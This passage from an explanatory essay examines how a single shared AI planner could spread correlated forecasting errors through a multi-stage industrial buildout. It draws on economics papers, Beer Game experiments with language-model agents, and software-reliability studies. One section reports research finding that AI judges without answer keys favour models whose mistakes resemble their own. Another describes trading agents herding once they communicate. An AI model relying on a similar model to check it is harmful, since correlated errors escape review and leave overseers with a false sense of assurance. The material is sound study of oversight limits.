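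Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008), in *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, measured how closely 117 US industries moved together, using quarterly data from 1972 to 2007. The growth rate of total industrial production had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points at an annual rate. When they left out the covariances between industries, the figure fell to 1.9 points, so most of the volatility came from industries rising and falling together. The size of the largest industries made little difference, although the biggest 20 accounted for more than half of production.

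Industries can move together because one event hits them all or because trouble in one spreads to the others. In a purely statistical analysis, common factors accounted for about 90% of the variation in total output, but the analysis could not separate these two causes. Foerster and colleagues therefore used a model of the links between industries to remove the effects of those links from the data. This is a mathematical version of cutting the links between the five firms to distinguish a common-mode error from a cascade.

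After this adjustment, common shocks explained about 81% of the variation from 1972 to 1983, and about 50% from 1984 to 2007. Common shocks had become smaller, while shocks specific to single industries had stayed about the same size. Links between industries could not alone explain how closely the industries moved together. In the earlier period, the average correlation between two industries was 0.27, but the model produced only 0.05 when each industry had independent shocks.

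A shortage of a material such as steel reduces this quarter's production of transformers, but a shortage of capital goods such as machine tools also reduces production in later years, because the plants that didn't get the tools have less capacity. A buildout consists largely of orders for capital goods, so the effects of its errors should last longer than those of errors in ordinary production.

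These common shocks could have been changes in oil prices or interest rates, and Foerster and colleagues note that some may have begun in a single industry outside their data, such as finance. They were not forecasting errors by a shared planner, but the study shows that real industries already have both common shocks and shocks that spread. If a shared planner added common errors, an economist looking only at falling output would find it hard to distinguish them from these other shocks.

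### How orders swing more widely up the chain

Errors about demand pass up a supply chain from customer to supplier, while material shortages pass down it. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as demand information moves up the chain.

Changes in demand can be amplified along a supply chain even if every firm follows a reasonable rule. Suppose each firm wants enough stock and incoming orders to cover three weeks of expected demand, and moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new week's orders. If a shop's customers buy 10 more cases than usual, the shop raises its weekly forecast by 2 and its target stock by 6. It therefore orders 16 extra cases, 10 to replace the extra sales and 6 to build up stock. Its supplier applies the same rule to those 16 and orders about 26 extra. The next firm orders 41 extra, and the factory at the end of the chain starts making 66 extra. If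 the increase in demand was temporary, they all end up with too much stock and cut their orders sharply.

Longer delivery times make the effect stronger because firms have to cover more weeks of demand. Ordering in large batches also strengthens it, as does ordering more than needed during a shortage in the hope of getting a bigger share. People add to the effect when they forget about goods they have ordered but not yet received.

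### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s, shows the bullwhip effect in a classroom. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain. They can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to arrive and a delivery takes two more. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

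In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with copies of one language model. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game.

In the best set-up, where the agents also saw customer demand and had a spending limit, their average cost was 80% below the student teams' average. Without that help, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini still ran up 33% lower costs than the students, while agents using an older model, GPT-4o mini, ran up more than twice the students' costs.

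The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a few very bad results raised the student teams' average cost to $3,207. The median team's cost was only $1,735. Costs over 20 weeks ranged from about $700 to $8,800, even after the researchers excluded one team that had spent over $200,000. The best agents averaged $652, which is 62% below the median team and only 6% below the best one. The paper is also inconsistent about which of Alibaba's small Qwen models produced this result.

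Average costs alone make the agents look more reliable than they were. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same demand and instructions. With Qwen, the average cost was $1,585 and the standard deviation was 26% of that. With GPT-5 mini, the standard deviation was 45% of the average, and the worst run cost $8,644, more than twice the average.

The differences between runs grew along the supply chain and over time. In any given week, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, but the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. Each player's orders also varied more as the weeks passed, because a slightly unusual order changed the stock on which the next decision depended. Long and colleagues call this growing instability the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand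 could not have caused it.

The researchers explain this with a mathematical model in which each firm follows a forecasting rule like the one above but adds a random, independent error to its target stock every week. With three weeks of cover and a forecast that moves a fifth of the way each week, the variance of orders grows by a factor of at least 2.6 at each step up the chain, and each firm's own errors add to it. If demand were constant and errors varied equally across firms, the factory's orders would have at least five times the standard deviation of the retailer's.

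This instability is noise, or variation between identical runs, not a shared bias. A bias toward over-ordering in every run would raise the average cost without necessarily making the runs differ more. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when one model makes erratic decisions at several stages, but it does not test a planner with the wrong target.

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, which normally reduces noise, but the orders still varied widely from run to run. They blame the agents' ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting deliveries already on the way, which recur each time the model is asked. So a systematic weakness may turn small random differences into large ones.

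Two changes did make the agents steadier:

| Qwen agents, 25-week game | Average cost, compared with untrained agents | Standard deviation, as a share of average cost | Worst run, compared with untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 26% | – |
| Trained on the whole chain | 40% lower | 13% | 52% lower |
| Untrained, with a spending limit | 22% lower | 12% | 45% lower |

During training, the agents played simulated games, and the researchers adjusted the model to favour decisions that led to lower costs. They pooled the experience of all four positions in one model. When they trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the agents did worse than with no training.

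The spending limit stopped agents from placing huge orders in a panic. But the researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had chosen it themselves. In the buildout, the planner has only its forecast of 100 data centres, so a similar limit would allow 200. It could prevent the component maker from accidentally preparing for 500, but it wouldn't stop five firms from building for 100 when customers want 70. Also, if demand was set too high in the simulated games used for training, the trained model might order too much at every stage that used it.

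### A bias all the agents had

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that agents running DeepSeek and OpenAI models made the same mistake in the Beer Game. They ran each set-up 32 times, for 20 weeks each time. Weekly demand varied at random between zero and eight cases, and its distribution never changed. Even so, when all four agents used the same model, the variance of orders grew by 74% to 82% along the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. A simple formula that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, so the game did not make it inevitable.

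The researchers then estimated how strongly each agent's orders depended on its stock and on the goods it was still waiting for. Agents in every set-up gave too little weight to the goods on the way, as people do. The agents included stronger and weaker models from two developers, so switching to the other developer's models would probably not have removed the bias.

When Jiang and colleagues gave a model that reasoned better to just one firm, either the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that firm's costs fell but the supply chain's total costs rose. The stronger agent responded more cleverly to distorted orders, but its responses became a new source of distortion for the next firm. The same model helped a little at the retailer, which saw real customer demand. When every agent could see the others' stock and unfilled orders, orders varied less in all the set-ups.

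Larger buffers can add to the swings if each firm builds them separately. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave Beer Game agents different attitudes to risk. Cautious agents, which ordered extra stock to avoid running out, produced the strongest bullwhip effect. Agents that kept very little stock came second, because they had to place sudden large orders when they ran out. Agents that balanced the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out produced the steadiest orders. If a planner's buffers turned out to be too small, telling all five firms to refill them at once could therefore cause new swings.

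All these experiments used models that were small or are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may place steadier orders. The game is also much simpler than a buildout. It has one product and one supply chain, deliveries take weeks, and players can correct a bad order the following week.

In a buildout, the goods on the way are plants under construction. If the industry needs 30 more data centres and each takes four years to build, a planner that counts only open ones will calculate a gap of 30 every year and order 120 in all before the first ones open. If it counts half of the unfinished ones, it will still order about 56. A shared planner has a record of everything it has ordered at every stage, while players in the Beer Game have no such record for the other stages. But if it gave that record too little weight, it would repeat the mistake at all five stages, and the stages' plans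 would still match.

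## When is one shared planner better than many separate ones?

A production chain can make only as much as its smallest stage allows, so stages that need one another lose output when their plans do not match. Avoiding that loss is the strongest argument for a shared planner, and it holds even if the planner is no more accurate than the separate ones it replaces.

In the earlier example of five firms, each firm's capacity is the number of data centres a year it could support. Suppose the right number is 100 at every stage, each planner's capacity decision has a 10% error, and the chain's output equals the smallest of the five capacities.

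If each stage has its own independent planner, average output is about 88, because the smallest of five draws from a normal curve is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The chain's output reaches 80 only if all five stages do. Each stage has a 97.7% chance of reaching 80, so the chain has an 89% chance (0.977⁵). The average stage still has capacity for 100, so nearly 12% of the capacity the firms built is idle.

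If one planner sets all five capacities, every stage has the same error, so the firms lose nothing to mismatches. Output averages 100 and falls below 80 in only 2.3% of cases.

### Twenty firms in each stage

If each stage has twenty independent firms, their errors average out within the stage before the stages have to match. Each stage's error shrinks to 2.2%, as it did for the transformer makers, so average output is about 97 and a fall below 80 is practically impossible.

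The single planner's average of 100 also overstates its performance, because it counts output above 100 as fully useful. If customers want only 100 data centres, the surplus in good years doesn't make up for the shortfall in bad ones. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Who plans | Average output | Chance of output below 80 | Average output if customers want only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
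| One independent planner per stage | 88.4 | 11% | 88.3 |
| One planner for all stages, 10% error | 100 | 2.3% | 96.0 |
| Twenty independent firms per stage | 97.4 | Negligible | 97.4 |
| Twenty firms per stage, all 100 firms' errors correlated at 0.3 | 97.8 | 0.08% | 96.5 |
| One planner for all stages, 5% error | 100 | 0.003% | 98.0 |
| Twenty independent planners, each running one firm in every stage | 100 | Negligible | 99.1 |

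According to the last column, a shared planner does better on average than twenty independent firms per stage if its error is below about 6.6%. With only one stage, its error would have to be below 2.2%. The need for stages to match therefore makes sharing much easier to justify. However, large shortfalls are still more common under a shared planner. With a 6.6% error, it leaves output below 90 about 6% of the time, compared with about 1 time in 50,000 for the independent firms.

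The first row also describes an industry in which all twenty transformer makers use one model, all twenty chip makers use another, and so on. This is the worst arrangement in the table, because firms making the same product share errors that could otherwise offset one another, and the errors still differ between stages that need to match. It could easily arise if each trade association recommended a planning package to its own members.

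The last row has the opposite pattern. Each planner matches its own five firms, and the twenty planners' errors offset one another. An ensemble of all the forecasts could do better still, if somebody could build one.

### Parallel producers and successive stages

Correlated errors hurt among parallel producers, which make the same thing, and can help between successive stages, which need one another's output. An example by the economist Roy Radner, which Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, describe, makes it possible to put both cases in one formula. Two members of a team make errors e₁ and e₂, and their joint loss is e₁² + e₂² + 2qe₁e₂. If both errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average loss is:

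2σ²(1 + qρ)

For two transformer makers, q is positive, because two surpluses are worse together than a surplus and a shortage. At q = 1, the loss is the square of their total error. For a transformer maker and a chip maker, q is negative, and at q = −1 the loss is the square of the difference between their errors. Raising ρ therefore increases the loss for the two transformer makers but reduces it for the transformer maker and the chip maker.

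Partial sharing brings only part of the benefit. With one planner per stage and a correlation of ρ between stages, the average shortfall in the five-stage chain is 1.163σ√(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.3, average output is about 90, only two points higher than with independent planners. Halving the shortfall takes a correlation of 0.75.

The rule for successive stages applies to errors in a common target, but not to errors in ratios such as yield. When every stage shares the same error in a ratio, the error compounds along the chain.

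The example also leaves out several ways in which separate firms limit a mismatch:

- Firms hold no stock and cannot buy from outside the chain. A chip maker that could import wafers would not have to wait for the local wafer plant.
- Planners do not communicate. Real firms sign contracts, and a builder that cannot get enough transformers on paper may scale back before it breaks ground.
- Capacity stays fixed. In practice, the narrowest stage can charge high prices, which gives it both a reason and the money to expand.

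Firms are therefore likely to notice a mismatch and start to correct it. A wrong target shared by every stage can last much longer, as the order books in the invented buildout showed. The table weights both errors equally, so it probably makes the shared planner look somewhat better than it would be over a decade.

### Relying too much on a published forecast

The stages might be able to match without a shared planner if everyone could see the same published forecast and also used their own information. Morris and Shin modeled people who have both kinds of information. Each person tries to be close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does, with a weight r, between 0 and 1, on the second aim. One person's gain from the second aim is another's loss, so it adds nothing to total welfare.

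Each person sees a public signal y, whose precision (one divided by its variance) is α, and a private signal x with precision β. The errors in these signals are all independent. In equilibrium, each person chooses:

(αy + (1−r)βx) / (α + (1−r)β)

If r is 0, people weight each signal by its precision. As r rises, they put more weight on the public signal because it better predicts what others will do. They therefore overreact to errors in the public signal, even though each person acts rationally.

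Morris and Shin found that a more precise public signal can leave people further from the truth on average. They concluded that an official body should be cautious about publishing when private forecasters are already well informed. Svensson (2006) replied in a comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the result requires extreme conditions. A small gain in public precision does harm only if the ratio of public to private precision, α/β, is below (2r−1)(1−r), which is never more than 1/8. If private forecasts have a 10% error, the public forecast must have an error of at least 28% for this to happen. Svensson thought this very unlikely because central banks put far more resources into forecasting than any private firm does. If the two kinds of forecast are equally precise, people are always closer to the truth with the public one than without it.

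Svensson's reply settles the problem for each transformer maker's own error, but not for the industry's total error. Suppose each maker's own forecast has a 10% error, a published forecast also has a 10% error, and r, the strength of the firms' wish to act alike, is 0.75. Each firm then puts 80% of its weight on the published forecast, instead of the 50% it would if r were 0. Compared with having no published forecast, each firm's error falls from 10% to 8.2%, as Svensson's argument implies. But the industry's total error rises from 2.2% to about 8.0%, because all twenty plans share the published forecast's error. Even if r were 0, the total error would be 5.1%. Morris and Shin mention that somebody who cared only about the average action of many people would want them to put little weight on the public signal. For twenty firms and equally precise forecasts, the weight that minimizes the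 total error is 1/21, or about 5%.

They also call the example simplistic, because private forecasts usually draw on some of the same information. If the firms' own errors were correlated, the published forecast would do less harm and might reduce the total error.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but showed that more precise public information can still do harm when public and private signals are correlated. In their example, a central bank can publish one of two estimates. The more precise one has half the error variance of the other, but part of its error also appears in everyone's private information. When the bank's own source contains twice as much of this shared error as each private signal, publishing the more precise estimate makes people's mean squared error about 12% higher than publishing the less precise one. Svensson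 considered a smaller share of common error more sensible, and under that assumption the more precise estimate is better.

Morris and colleagues also warn that the more successfully a central bank shapes expectations, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for information. A shared planner that learned from order books would have the same problem, because it would be learning from its own orders.

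### When is agreement worth a common error?

Agreement adds nothing to welfare in Morris and Shin's contest, but stages that depend on one another benefit from it. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) builds a more general model that allows for both cases. When information is imperfect, common errors make total activity too high or too low (volatility), and private errors make people's actions differ (dispersion). A stronger wish to act alike reduces dispersion but increases volatility.

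Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error reduces welfare. One of their applications is a new industry in which each firm's investment earns more when others invest too. *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005), an earlier version of the work, gives the algebra. If each extra unit of average investment raises every firm's return by 0.25, a given variance of common error reduces welfare only half as much as the same variance of private error. Firms ignore the benefit their investment brings to others, so they coordinate less than they should. More precise public information always helps in this industry, even if it makes total investment more volatile.

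Angeletos and Pavan also prove a general version of the rule for parallel producers and successive stages. They hold the accuracy of everyone's forecasts fixed and change only how correlated the errors are. If the economy's equilibrium is otherwise efficient, more correlation raises welfare when actions are complements, meaning that each person wants to do more when others do more. It lowers welfare when actions are substitutes, meaning that each person wants to do less when others do more. A chip plant and a power station are complements, and two transformer factories are substitutes.

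The proof assumes many small, similar decision-makers and losses that grow with the square of the error. Five large firms in a chain limited by its tightest bottleneck do not fit those assumptions well, so the theorem supports the direction of the rule but not the numbers in the table. The theorem also excludes markets with other distortions. If firms already build too much because they are competing for the same customers, better information can bring them closer to a bad outcome.

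### Who approves each project?

Besides setting a target, a planner decides which projects go ahead. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects these decisions when decision-makers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two extremes: a polyarchy, where several units decide separately and one may accept a project that another has rejected, and a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at each level.

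Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and two evaluators judge independently.

| Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy: either evaluator can accept | 96% | 36% |
| Hierarchy: both must accept | 64% | 4% |
| Either structure, if both evaluators use the same model | 80% | 20% |

A polyarchy, in which either of two evaluators can approve a project, suits cheap experiments, where missing a good idea is worse than trying a bad one. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, is better for a chip plant that could lose money for decades. If both evaluators rely on one model that always gives them the same answer, the structure makes no difference because the second evaluation adds no information.

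The shared model's figures lie exactly halfway between the other two because, for any acceptance rate p, a hierarchy accepts p² of projects, a polyarchy accepts 2p − p², and the average of these is p. So whatever the gains and losses, at least one of the independent structures does at least as well as a shared model of the same accuracy, before accounting for the resources the extra evaluations require.

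A more accurate model can overcome this. If good and bad projects are equally common, and the model accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, it beats both structures unless the loss from a bad project is more than about four times the gain from a good one, or less than about a quarter of it. Extra evaluations also cost money, and *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes that cost when working out the best size for each kind of organisation. Adding evaluators also cannot remove all error. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in human organizations*, discusses a theorem that a perfectly reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, and points out that this takes infinitely many parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

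Centralisation can also make the quality of decisions vary more over time. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) describes a system in which the people in charge appoint later managers. The quality of managers varies more from one period to the next when fewer people make the appointments. A very capable person at the centre does a great deal of good, but only while in charge. An industry that replaced its shared planner with a new version every year would face a similar risk, since one poor version would affect every project approved that year.

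### Can one planner know enough?

So far, we have assumed that the shared planner has at least as much information as the firms. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a well-informed planning board could direct an economy efficiently. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek replied that a central planner could not have all the information firms have, because much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a lorry that is about to return half empty, or spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. The people on the spot know these things but often can't put them into words, and if they had to report them before acting, they would act too late. Prices let them use this knowledge without sharing it. If a mine floods and copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and transformer makers use less of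 it without needing to know about the flood.

In the five-stage chain, with one planner per stage and no communication between them, local planners would need an error of about 3.4% to match a central planner with a 10% error, if customers want only 100 data centres. With twenty independent firms per stage, local planners could do as well with the same 10% error. Prices can help the stages match, but less so in a fast buildout, because today's transformer price reflects today's shortage, while a new factory will sell into the market several years from now.

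Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that advanced AI would weaken Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, for example by learning from sensors, transcripts and the work of skilled employees. It also lets a headquarters process far more information than a group of human managers could.

Their mathematical model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets with local managers who each own their own. Whoever owns an asset has a stronger reason to invest effort in it. If local knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the assets, as Hayek's argument implies. If it can, the answer depends on how much the headquarters raises the value of effort by directing the assets together, and on how much a manager could achieve alone. For five similar managers who could each achieve 20% alone,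 central ownership is certainly better if joint direction multiplies that value by more than 1.3. If the headquarters can process information about only two of the five, the threshold rises to 3.25. AI would lower the threshold again by letting the headquarters process more information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw some of their evidence from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These examples show that a headquarters can take over decisions that once needed local judgement. But a shop finds out within days whether it baked or ordered too much, while a planner of chip plants has to wait longer to discover a mistake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig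 still expect local decisions to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and possibly in periods of turbulence and innovation, both of which could occur in a rapid buildout.

Their model also leaves out forecasting errors. It covers who has the information and the incentive to use it, and whether a headquarters can handle it all, but not what happens if the headquarters draws the wrong conclusion.

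Acemoglu (2023), in a column also published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, notes Hayek's view that the dispersed knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics". If that is right, even a very powerful language model could not collect it. The column also raises a difficulty for Hayek's side of the debate, since markets may no longer use dispersed knowledge either if a few large companies supply the AI that everyone consults.

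*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that AI could move decisions away from the centre. Headquarters also have knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to run a supply chain or market a product. If AI passed this knowledge to local owners, a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less need to belong to one. Goldfarb also cites online marketplaces, which handle payments and logistics for many small sellers who still make their own decisions. By analogy, the five stages could use a common system to match their orders while each firm kept its own forecast.

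Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to AI, and he thinks competition between several models would help secure it. But wide access alone does not make firms' errors independent. If the twenty transformer makers all got their forecasts from the same language model, they would share many errors even though each decided for itself.

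## How could a shared error be noticed and limited?

When separate planners give different numbers, at least one must be wrong, and the firms can find this out before they build anything. A shared planner removes this warning because it gives every firm the same number.

Even when planners work separately, their forecasts usually differ from each other by less than they differ from the true outcome. If each planner's error has standard deviation σ and the errors have correlation ρ, the forecasts in a large group spread around their average with a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ). The planners share the rest of the error, so comparing their forecasts can't reveal it. If σ is 10%, the spread is 10% when ρ is 0. It falls to 6.6% when ρ is 0.56, the correlation between the errors of three leading AI models that judged answers, and to 4.5% when ρ is 0.8, about the correlation for economists who forecast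 growth. At a correlation of 0.8, a firm that used the spread to measure its uncertainty would hold less than half the buffer it needed.

### Results from the choices nobody made

If every transformer maker uses the same winding process, nobody learns how well a rejected process would have worked. Suppose a new process succeeds in 80% of plants and the old one in 60%, and a planner gives up on the new process if it fails in the first plant. A shared planner then has a 20% chance of dropping the better process for the whole industry. If five firms each try it and follow the same rule, the chance that all five drop it is about 1 in 3,000, provided their failures are independent. On average one of the five still drops it, but that firm can learn from the others.

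Hedden and Raghavan simulated a longer version, in which 1,000 people chose one after another between two options of unknown quality. They all started with the same small sample of results, and each picked the option with the better average so far. In the monoculture, everyone saw all the earlier results, while in the polyculture, people were split into groups and saw only their own group's results. A simulation counted as a failure if all the results together did not point to the better option at the end, regardless of how well people's choices had turned out along the way. The monoculture failed more often, and the failure rate fell as the number of groups rose. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to fail whatever the quality of the two options.

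They also give reasons why such failures may be rarer in practice. Google and Netflix deliberately show some lower-rated results to find out whether the ratings are right. People who ignore a recommendation, or who want something unusual, also produce information that others can use. A planner with authority over a whole industry would have few such people to learn from, because managers would have to follow the plan, so its designers would have to build in deliberate experiments.

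Firms that compete for the same worker or plant site have to try different options, because only one of them can get the favourite. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which all firms saw how every hire turned out. The polyculture still hired better people than the ordinary monoculture, and firms learned more from its results about which candidates were best. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information hired better people than either and produced about as much information as the polyculture.

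### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

The results of the chosen plan can also mislead. If a planner warns of a transformer shortage, builders may order early and cause one. If it warns of a copper shortage and mines expand in time to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in a 2020 paper.

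In the buildout, suppose that outside customers want 28 data centres and the five firms rent space equal to 60% of whatever they build. If the planner forecasts 100, the firms build 100 and rent 60, so total demand is 88. If the planner then uses 88 as its next forecast, demand is about 81, and after another round about 76. The forecasts approach 70, the only forecast that would come true, but each round removes only 40% of the remaining error. If the firms rented 90% of what they built, each round would remove only 10%.

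Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if it fits the conditions it produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable forecast if the response to the forecast is weak enough, as it is here. But if each result takes years to appear, a planner may not have time for many rounds. It could save most of that time by counting outside customers separately. A forecast of 100 assumes that these customers will take 40 data centres, so the planner would see in the first round that they had taken only 28.

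### Can another AI model check the planner?

A second model can review thousands of plans cheaply, but it may approve mistakes it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models judge other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

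For example, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta 67% of the time. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Meta's model got 51%. Accurate judges resemble accurate models, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

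The effect was stronger for small judges, and all the judges are now several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current models. The cause probably still applies, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and so tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't reliably avoid this, since the judges also favoured similar models from other developers. A planner's checker should therefore be a model that has made different mistakes on similar problems, or use evidence that doesn't come from a model, such as meter readings.

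### One model is easier to inspect and correct

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture might make discrimination and other faults easier to find, because every outcome depends directly on one algorithm's ranking. In a polyculture, outcomes depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms choose. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a shared planner assumes a yield of 90% when the true figure is 80% can change one number and improve every later plan. If a hundred separate planners made the same error, engineers would have to find it in each one.

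But a correction comes too late for plants that firms have already built, and a central update can spread a new fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. A planner's operators could lower this risk by trying each new version on a few plants first, but known errors would then stay in the other plants' plans for longer.

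### How much independence can firms buy?

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same requirements. Each version went through a million tests, and many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, as the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts. On 1,255 of the tests, at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many tests as would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

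Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. If the second version also fails on a tenth of the inputs where the first fails, both fail on one input in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures, but a tenth of the rate for one version alone. A University of Washington lecture slide describes the possible benefit of extra versions as additive rather than multiplicative.

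Supporters of using several versions of a program criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two answered that it examined only whether versions fail independently, so it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. But without evidence, nobody should assume that versions are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't provide this evidence for software that must almost never fail. Planning models that forecast years ahead have a similar problem, because they produce few results to compare.

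Writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one, which was once a major obstacle. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started to experiment with many versions again. But if one language model writes all the versions, they could share even more errors than the versions written by the 27 programmers.

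### Training different models on the same data

Firms may all have to train their models on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to keep such models from all failing on the same case. It separates errors due to chance in training from errors due to gaps in the data. Retraining from a different random start can correct the errors due to chance, but it can't supply missing data.

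Suppose one site in 1,000 has a soil in which foundations sink, and the shared dataset covers 1,000 sites. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes no site with this soil, in which case every model trained on it will probably approve such sites. With data on 5,000 sites, the chance of including none falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems of this kind, each tenfold reduction in the chance that all the models fail requires a minimum amount of extra data, however many models the firms train.

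Retraining works much better when errors come mainly from chance in the training process. Suppose a training method is stable enough to give the same answer, from the same random start, in 99% of comparisons between two datasets. If a single run has a 10% chance of getting a case wrong, the paper's bound limits the chance that three runs all get it wrong to 2.7%, for at least nine datasets in ten. However, making a method this stable takes so much data that firms would usually do better to divide the data and train each model on a separate part.

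Dividing the data among several models makes each one less accurate, but they are less likely to all be wrong together. Cohen and colleagues note that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset often fail together less frequently than two copies of one model trained on the whole dataset. This is useful for a warning system, where one differing forecast is enough to prompt someone to check. It doesn't necessarily reduce the industry's total error, which depends on the average forecast. The results are purely mathematical and cover only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a site.

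A vendor could combine the separate models into an ensemble. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party notes that ensembles help more when each model misses important aspects of the problem. But a single combined forecast hides any disagreement among the models, so the vendor should publish their separate forecasts with it. This would take almost no extra work once the models exist. The larger drawback is having to keep weaker models in use because they make different mistakes.

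### Keeping separate planners separate

Planners can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different underlying models doesn't stop interacting agents from herding, and that the agents need separate environments. Adding agents doesn't help either, because their shared error doesn't average out, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also points out.

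In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 AI agents $100,000 each in imaginary money to invest in US shares over seven trading days. The agents came from four model families and worked in groups of ten. Some groups worked in isolation, while others communicated, for example through message boards or shared notes. In two of the four families, the groups that communicated came to hold far more of the same shares than the isolated group.

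However, agents that had no contact with each other also chose the same shares, and sometimes their choices matched completely, so similar holdings alone don't prove that agents copied each other. Fayaz and colleagues recommend measuring herding against a group whose agents have had no contact. There was only one group for each combination of model family and type of communication, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

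These results suggest that planners should submit their forecasts before they see anyone else's. The Working Party similarly advises people to write down their initial positions before a meeting starts. But separate planners can't match the stages of a buildout until they share their plans, so firms could collect independent forecasts first and then agree on one target.

### Changing the rules instead of the models

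Kohli used the simulated market of AI wealth managers to compare ways of preventing them from all selling at once. The table shows how each change affected the clients' risk-adjusted annual return and the fall that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall | Effect on clients' annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change | No measurable change |
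| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger | −2.3 percentage points |
| Large trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | +0.4 points |
| Different risk settings for each client | 52% smaller | No measurable change |
| A cap on agents' daily trading in busy periods | 27% to 59% smaller | No measurable change |
| Spread trades, different settings and a cap | 63% smaller | No reliable change |

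Noise failed because it made the agents trade far more often but didn't stop them from selling together. When a false signal reached every provider, the combination in the last row also cut the resulting fall from 1.2% to about 0.6%, without making any opinion more accurate.

Suppose all five firms in a buildout cancel orders when 10% of data-centre space is empty. Suppliers could then lose most of their business in a month. Different thresholds, for instance between 6% and 14%, would spread out the cancellations. But a firm with a higher threshold may keep building capacity that nobody needs, a cost that Kohli's market doesn't include. Varying the thresholds is better at preventing a sudden collapse than at correcting a wrong target.

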